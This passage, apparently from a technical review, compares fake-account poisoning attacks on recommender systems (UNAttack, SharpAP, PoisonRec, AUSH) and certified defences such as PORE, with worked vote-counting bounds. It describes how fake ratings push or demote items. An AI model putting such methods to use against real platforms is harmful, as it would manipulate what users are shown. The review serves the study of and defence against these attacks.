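| MovieLens-100K, no attack | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| MovieLens-100K, co-visitation | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| MovieLens-100K, UNAttack | 2.02 | 1.59 |
| Amazon, no attack | 0.36 | 0.33 |
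| Amazon, random | 1.84 | 8.74 |
| Amazon, co-visitation | 4.37 | 28.90 |
| Amazon, UNAttack | 13.04 | 36.51 |

On the two sparse datasets, UNAttack reached more than twice as many users on BPR-MF as on the method it was designed for. The ratio was even larger for the co-visitation accounts, which reached 29% of Amazon users on BPR-MF and 4% on user-based CF. Items that people often rate together with the target identify a group of users with similar tastes, and a fake account that rates those items gets a vector close to the group's. An attack based on co-occurrence can therefore also work on a model that never computes it.

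As predicted, random fillers on MovieLens-100K left user-based CF unchanged and raised BPR-MF's figure from 0.52% to 1.28%. UNAttack's optimised fillers added only another 0.31 percentage points, so most of the gain on this dataset came from the general boost that any interaction gives the target.

The differences between datasets follow the number of draws in BPR training, assuming that training takes one step per interaction and samples unobserved items uniformly. About 72% of each dataset's ratings were left for training.

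| | Share of cells filled | Fake accounts | Draws of each item as unobserved, per pass | UNAttack's hit ratio on BPR-MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 6.3% | 9 | 43 | 1.59% |
| FilmTrust | 1.1% | 15 | 12 | 22.66% |
| Amazon | 0.4% | 24 | 7 | 36.51% |

On the Amazon data, 24 fake accounts raise the target's score 24 times per training pass, while draws of the target as an unobserved item lower it only about seven times. On MovieLens-100K, the fake accounts raise the score nine times per pass, and these draws lower it 43 times.

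Some of the transfer figures are doubtful. When the number of fake accounts doubled to 2% on the Amazon data, the random attack's hit ratio on BPR-MF apparently fell from 8.74% to 1.32%, and the average and bandwagon attacks fell similarly. A misplaced decimal point would explain this better than any property of the model. Chen and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for their BPR model, which used vectors of 20 numbers, so readers can't check whether it was well trained.

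All the attacks were much weaker when user-based CF measured similarity by Euclidean distance instead of cosine or correlation. A fake account's ratings can easily point in the same direction as a genuine user's, but it is harder to make them close in distance. Using more neighbours increased the attack's reach on FilmTrust and Amazon, but going beyond 30 on MovieLens-100K reduced it, possibly because the extra neighbours included genuine users who had rated the target.

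### Attacks designed on a surrogate

The accounts that Xie and colleagues built on a WRMF surrogate lost half their strength on BPR-MF. They argue that such accounts are fitted too closely to the surrogate, and they propose a correction called SharpAP, which adds one step to each round of the attack:

1. Train the surrogate on the genuine data and the current fake accounts.
2. Shift the surrogate's parameters a short distance in the direction that hurts the attack most.
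3. Improve the fake accounts against this shifted model instead of the original one.

The shifted model stands in for an unknown recommender on which the attack would do badly. The justification is a bound on the attacker's loss. If the parameters $\theta^v$ of the platform's model lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's parameters $\theta^*$, then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^v) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\epsilon^2,$$

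where $\kappa$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Ordinary attacks reduce only the first term on the right, and SharpAP reduces the first two together.

The next table shows the percentage of genuine users with at least one of five randomly chosen targets in their top 20. The attack is from Tang and colleagues, with and without SharpAP. It is built on WRMF and uses fake accounts equal to 1% of users.

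| | WRMF | BPR-MF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, no attack | 6.14 | 2.94 | 4.17 |
| MovieLens-1M, attack | 7.43 | 3.33 | 4.91 |
| MovieLens-1M, attack with SharpAP | 7.83 | 4.34 | 6.42 |
| Gowalla, no attack | 1.19 | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| Gowalla, attack | 1.35 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Gowalla, attack with SharpAP | 1.42 | 1.89 | 2.13 |

SharpAP raised the gain on BPR-MF from 13% to 48% on MovieLens-1M and from 10% to 30% on Gowalla. On MovieLens-1M, the original attack's gain of 0.39 points was only slightly larger than the variation between runs (0.3 points), while the gain with SharpAP was clearly larger. The absolute effects are still small. On Gowalla, the attack with SharpAP reached an additional 0.44% of users, about 58 of 13,149.

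The original attack did not always lose strength on models other than its surrogate. On Gowalla it raised LightGCN's figure by 67% and WRMF's by 13%. The theory behind SharpAP also has a weakness, because rotating all of a factorisation model's user and item vectors together leaves every score unchanged, so even two copies of the same model can end training with parameters that are far apart. SharpAP's experimental success is therefore better evidence for the method than its theoretical bound is.

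Xie and colleagues attacked five recommenders, none of them item-based. Their argument cannot extend to item-based CF, which has no learned vectors that could lie near the surrogate's. Tang and colleagues did test item-based CF, on Gowalla. When the targets were popular, the accounts they built with WRMF gained more on item-based CF than on WRMF itself, so the two algorithms' different assumptions evidently don't prevent transfer in that direction.

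An attacker can also build a surrogate from item similarities. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' *Reverse Attack* (2021), the attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the past ratings. They use the site as an ordinary customer would, record its recommendations, and train a surrogate to estimate which items the platform's model treats as similar. They then design the attack on the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues report that it worked on various collaborative filtering algorithms. The approach suits both algorithms here because item-based CF stores item similarities explicitly and BPR-MF implies them through its item vectors.

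Other attacks need no surrogate. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out fake accounts, observes how often the platform recommends the targets, and adjusts its choices. Because such an attack adapts to each recommender separately, it is a better way to compare how vulnerable two algorithms are than fake accounts built for one of them, which may fail on the other only because they were not designed for it.

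### Density, conversion and the choice of target

Attacks worked better on sparse datasets in UNAttack's experiments, but the datasets differed in more than density. Each fake account had 106 fillers on MovieLens-100K and 10 on the Amazon data, which also had more fake accounts because it had more users. *Explaining the Performance of Collaborative Filtering Methods With Optimal Data Characteristics* (2023) describes earlier research in which explaining most of the variation in accuracy took about six or more dataset characteristics, including the shape of the rating matrix and the distribution of the ratings. One study it cites related six such characteristics to the robustness of three collaborative filtering algorithms. Two or three datasets are too few to separate that many influences.

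Cheng and colleagues show how much the dataset can change a comparison between models. They ran AUSH, an attack in which a neural network generates the fake accounts, against recommenders trained on pairs of items. The table gives the percentage of users with a target item in their top 50.

| | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | CiaoDVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 54.3 | 44.6 | 18.6 |
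| LightGCN | 51.0 | 1.3 | 21.0 |

On MovieLens-100K alone, the two models would appear about equally exposed, but on MovieLens-1M alone, LightGCN would appear more than 30 times safer.

The way a researcher converts ratings into implicit feedback also affects the comparison when one algorithm uses stars and the other does not. For example, the segment attack's account gives five stars to the target and three horror films, and one star to 46 random films. Item-based CF with adjusted cosine uses both the high and the low ratings. If the researcher counts every rating as a positive choice, BPR-MF learns from 50 positives, 46 of them random, and the account's vector is not close to any particular group. If the researcher keeps only ratings of 4 and 5, the account has four positives, which place its vector near those of horror fans. The same fake accounts would therefore be much less effective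 against BPR-MF under the first rule than under the second. Cheng and colleagues criticise an existing test library for converting attacks designed for star ratings to implicit data, which they consider unfair to those attacks.

Studies that name the same dataset may use different data. Xie and colleagues kept only the five-star ratings in MovieLens-1M, which left 226,310 of about a million. With 70% of those used for training, uniform sampling would draw each film as the unobserved item about 49 times per pass. Keeping every rating would raise that to about 177, so each fake interaction would count for less.

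Whether obscure items seem easier to push than popular ones depends on whether a study reports the gain in relative terms or in percentage points. On FilmTrust, UNAttack raised the hit ratio of obscure items from 0.01% to 8.27%, and that of items already popular with the recommender from 40.0% to 48.0%. Chen and colleagues describe the first as an 827-fold improvement and the second as 20%, and conclude that the effect is more obvious for obscure items. In percentage points the two gains are almost the same, 8.3 and 8.1. On MovieLens-100K the popular items gained 5.0 points and the obscure ones only 0.4. A test of the prediction that items with few raters are easier to push would therefore reach opposite results under the two measures.

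### How PORE combines many recommenders

The experiments so far measure particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn any of them. PORE, the defence by Jia and colleagues, instead limits the damage that any attack with a given number of fake accounts can do. It uses an ensemble, a group of recommenders that vote:

1. Draw $s$ different users at random and take only their ratings.
2. Train the base algorithm on this sample and have it recommend $N'$ items to each user in the sample. Users outside the sample get nothing.
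3. Repeat this $T$ times with new samples.
4. For each user, count how often each item came up, and recommend the $N$ most frequent.

If fake accounts are rare, most samples contain none, and a recommender trained on a clean sample votes exactly as it would have without an attack. Jia and colleagues used $N' = 1$, $N = 10$ and $T = 100{,}000$, with $s = 200$ for MovieLens-100K and $s = 500$ for MovieLens-1M.

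The item's share of the votes, $p_i$, is the fraction of samples in which the user gets item $i$ recommended. Training on every possible sample would give the exact share, but there are far too many, so PORE estimates upper and lower limits from the $T$ samples it has drawn. The limits are wide enough that the chance of the guarantee being wrong for any user is at most 0.1%. On MovieLens-100K, an item recommended to a user in 8% of the samples gets a lower limit of about 7.5%. With fewer samples, the limits widen and the guarantee weakens.

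### Counting the votes an attacker can control

The guarantee rests on a count. With $n$ genuine users there are $B = \binom{n}{s}$ possible samples, and a fraction $s/n$ of them include a given user. Adding $e$ fake accounts brings the totals to $n' = n + e$ accounts and $B' = \binom{n'}{s}$ possible samples, and a fraction $s/n'$ of these include the user. The difference between these two numbers of samples is the number that hold both the user and at least one fake account. Dividing it by the number of clean samples gives

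$$\sigma = \frac{s\,B'}{n'\,B} - \frac{s}{n}.$$

This $\sigma$ is a number and has nothing to do with the sigmoid function in BPR. It measures the votes an attacker might control, on the same scale as the shares $p_i$. For MovieLens-100K, with $n = 943$ and $s = 200$, one fake account gives

$$\sigma = \frac{200}{944}\cdot\frac{944}{744} - \frac{200}{943} = 0.2688 - 0.2121 = 0.057.$$

| Fake accounts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
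|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.057 | 0.129 | 0.219 | 0.480 | 2.03 |

The value can exceed 1 because the attack creates new samples, and with enough fake accounts these outnumber the clean ones.

In the worst case, an attacker decides every vote cast by a contaminated sample. An item with share $p_i$ keeps its clean votes, and a rival with share $p_j$ could collect up to $p_j + \sigma$. A proof that compared items one pair at a time would need $p_i > p_j + \sigma$. But a user appears, on average, in only 200 of every 943 samples, so no item's share can exceed $s/n = 0.212$. Three fake accounts give a $\sigma$ of 0.219, so no item could pass this test.

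PORE gets further by considering several rivals jointly. A single rival overtaking a good item doesn't remove it from a list of ten. For fewer than $r$ of the user's relevant items to survive, at least $N - r + 1$ other items must overtake the $r$-th strongest relevant one. With $N' = 1$ each contaminated sample has a single vote, so the attacker has to split the total of $\sigma$ among all those rivals. Leaving aside rounding, the guaranteed number is the largest $r$ for which

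$$\underline{p}_r > \min\left(\min_{1 \le c \le N-r+1}\frac{P_c + N'\sigma}{c},\;\; P_1 + \sigma\right).$$

Here $\underline{p}_r$ is the lower limit on the share of the $r$-th strongest relevant item. $P_c$ is the upper limit on the combined share of the $c$ weakest rivals among the $N - r + 1$ strongest. The fraction is the average share those rivals could reach if the attacker divided the votes evenly.

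Suppose a MovieLens-100K user has two relevant films, with shares of 0.08 and 0.02. The ten strongest other films have a combined share of 0.10, and the weakest of these has 0.005.

- With one fake account, the ten rivals can average at most (0.10 + 0.057)/10 = 0.016, so the first film is safe. To push out the second, nine rivals with a combined share of 0.095 would have to pass 0.02, and they can average only 0.017. Both films stay on the list.
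- With five, the ten rivals can average 0.058, and the first film still survives. The nine can average 0.064, so the second film loses its guarantee.

Comparing rivals one at a time would protect the first film against one fake account but not two, because 0.005 + 0.129 is more than 0.08. Counting the rivals together protects it against six fake accounts.

Certified precision is the guaranteed number of relevant items divided by $N$, averaged over the genuine users. This user contributes 0.2 with one fake account and 0.1 with five. Jia and colleagues count the films in a user's test data as relevant.

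The condition also limits how many fake accounts the method can certify against. Ten rival films with no clean votes could still average $\sigma/10$, and no film's share can be above 0.212. On MovieLens-100K with these settings, certified precision must therefore reach zero at 11 fake accounts, about 1.2% of users. By the same calculation, the guarantee on MovieLens-1M can withstand at most 27 fake accounts, or 0.45% of users. Smaller samples would raise these limits, because each one is less likely to include a fake account, but a recommender trained on fewer users is less accurate. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, larger samples gave higher certified precision against a few fake accounts, but that precision fell faster as the number of fake accounts grew.

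Raising $N'$, the number of items each base recommender suggests, had a similar effect. Certified precision improved against one fake account but fell sooner as the number of fake accounts grew, because each contaminated sample gave the attacker more votes.

Joint counting made a large practical difference. Jia and colleagues also adapted an earlier classifier guarantee that treats each item separately, and its certified precision on MovieLens-10M fell to zero with a single fake account.

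### PORE's results with each base algorithm

Splitting the data among many small recommenders could have greatly reduced accuracy, so Jia and colleagues compared the ensemble with a single model trained on all the ratings, with neither under attack. They used samples of 300 users for MovieLens-100K and 1,000 for MovieLens-1M, which were larger than those in the certified tests.

| | Precision at 10, single model | Precision at 10, ensemble | Recall at 10, single model | Recall at 10, ensemble |
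|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, item-based CF | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| MovieLens-100K, BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based CF | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 | 0.118 | 0.119 |

Voting barely reduced item-based CF's accuracy. On MovieLens-1M, voting raised BPR's precision by 12% but its recall by only 1%. A hit adds less to recall when the user has many test films, so the extra hits must have gone mostly to such users. Voting therefore improved BPR's recommendations for heavy users and left them about the same for everyone else.

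Under attack, the two ensembles had similar certified precision, recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall), except that the BPR ensemble had higher certified precision on MovieLens-1M. Its precision there was already 38% higher before the attack (0.363 against 0.263), so its lead under attack doesn't necessarily mean that it resists fake accounts better.

The certified results cannot measure how well an algorithm resists fake accounts. The proof assumes that one fake account in a sample gives the attacker complete control of that sample's votes, whichever algorithm casts them. Two algorithms that cast identical votes on clean data would therefore receive identical guarantees, even if a fake account would overturn every list from the first and change nothing in the second. The base algorithm affects certified precision only through its clean votes, and it does well if it tends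 to pick the same relevant film for a user whichever 200 people are in the sample.

A proof that used the properties of a particular algorithm could give a stronger guarantee, and Jia and colleagues suggest this as future work. In SAR, for example, one fake account adds at most one to the number of people who rated any pair of films. For films with hundreds of shared raters, that will rarely change a recommendation, but the current proof counts the whole sample as lost. Their theorem also allows a mixed ensemble, in which each base recommender uses an algorithm picked at random from a set. A platform could therefore combine item-based CF and BPR and keep the guarantee, though the experiments don't test this.

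The guarantee does not cover attacks that push a target item, and the same vote-counting argument would give little protection against them. A user's shares add up to at most 0.212, so the tenth film on the list has at most 0.021. In the worst case, a single fake account could give the target 0.057. At these settings, the argument therefore cannot rule out that one account gets the target onto every list, although no real attack is likely to come close to this worst case.

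The platform also needs clean data to calculate the guarantee. If the ratings already include fake accounts, PORE does not estimate the clean shares that the theorem requires.

### A tighter guarantee against limited accounts

PORE's guarantee holds even if each fake account rates every item in the catalogue. On MovieLens-100K, that is 1,682 ratings per account, compared with 106 for the average user. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) obtains stronger guarantees by assuming each account can rate only a limited number of items.

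They treat users and items as points in a graph and ratings as links. Each base recommender trains on a version of the graph from which the procedure has randomly deleted both individual ratings and whole accounts. An attack has no effect on a version that has lost all the fake ratings. With ten fake accounts of ten ratings each, deleting only ratings, each with probability 0.9, would remove all 100 fake ones in 0.003% of the versions, while deleting whole accounts with that probability would remove all ten in 35%. Deleting ratings as well helps when a fake account survives, especially if it has few ratings.

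Lai and colleagues compared their method with PORE on MovieLens-100K, with SAR as the base algorithm and a limit of ten ratings per fake account. The table gives certified precision for lists of ten.

| Fake accounts | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORE | 0.203 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Lai and colleagues' method | 0.209 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.018 |

Their method guaranteed 45% more relevant films than PORE against three fake accounts and 20% more against ten. But PORE's figures hold against accounts with any number of ratings, so the two guarantees cover different attackers. Both guarantees are weak in absolute terms. With three fake accounts, 0.3% of users, the guaranteed number of relevant films in a list of ten falls from two to less than one.

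PORE's precision without an attack is 0.203 in this table and 0.333 in the experiments by Jia and colleagues, mostly because the two teams split the data differently. Jia and colleagues kept 25% of each user's ratings for testing. Lai and colleagues kept 15%, so fewer films could count as relevant. Multiplying 0.333 by 15/25 gives 0.200, close to the figure in the table. Certified precision from the two papers is therefore not comparable, even for the same algorithm on the same dataset.

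Lai and colleagues did not test BPR, and their guarantee, like PORE's, covers only attacks that try to make the whole list worse.
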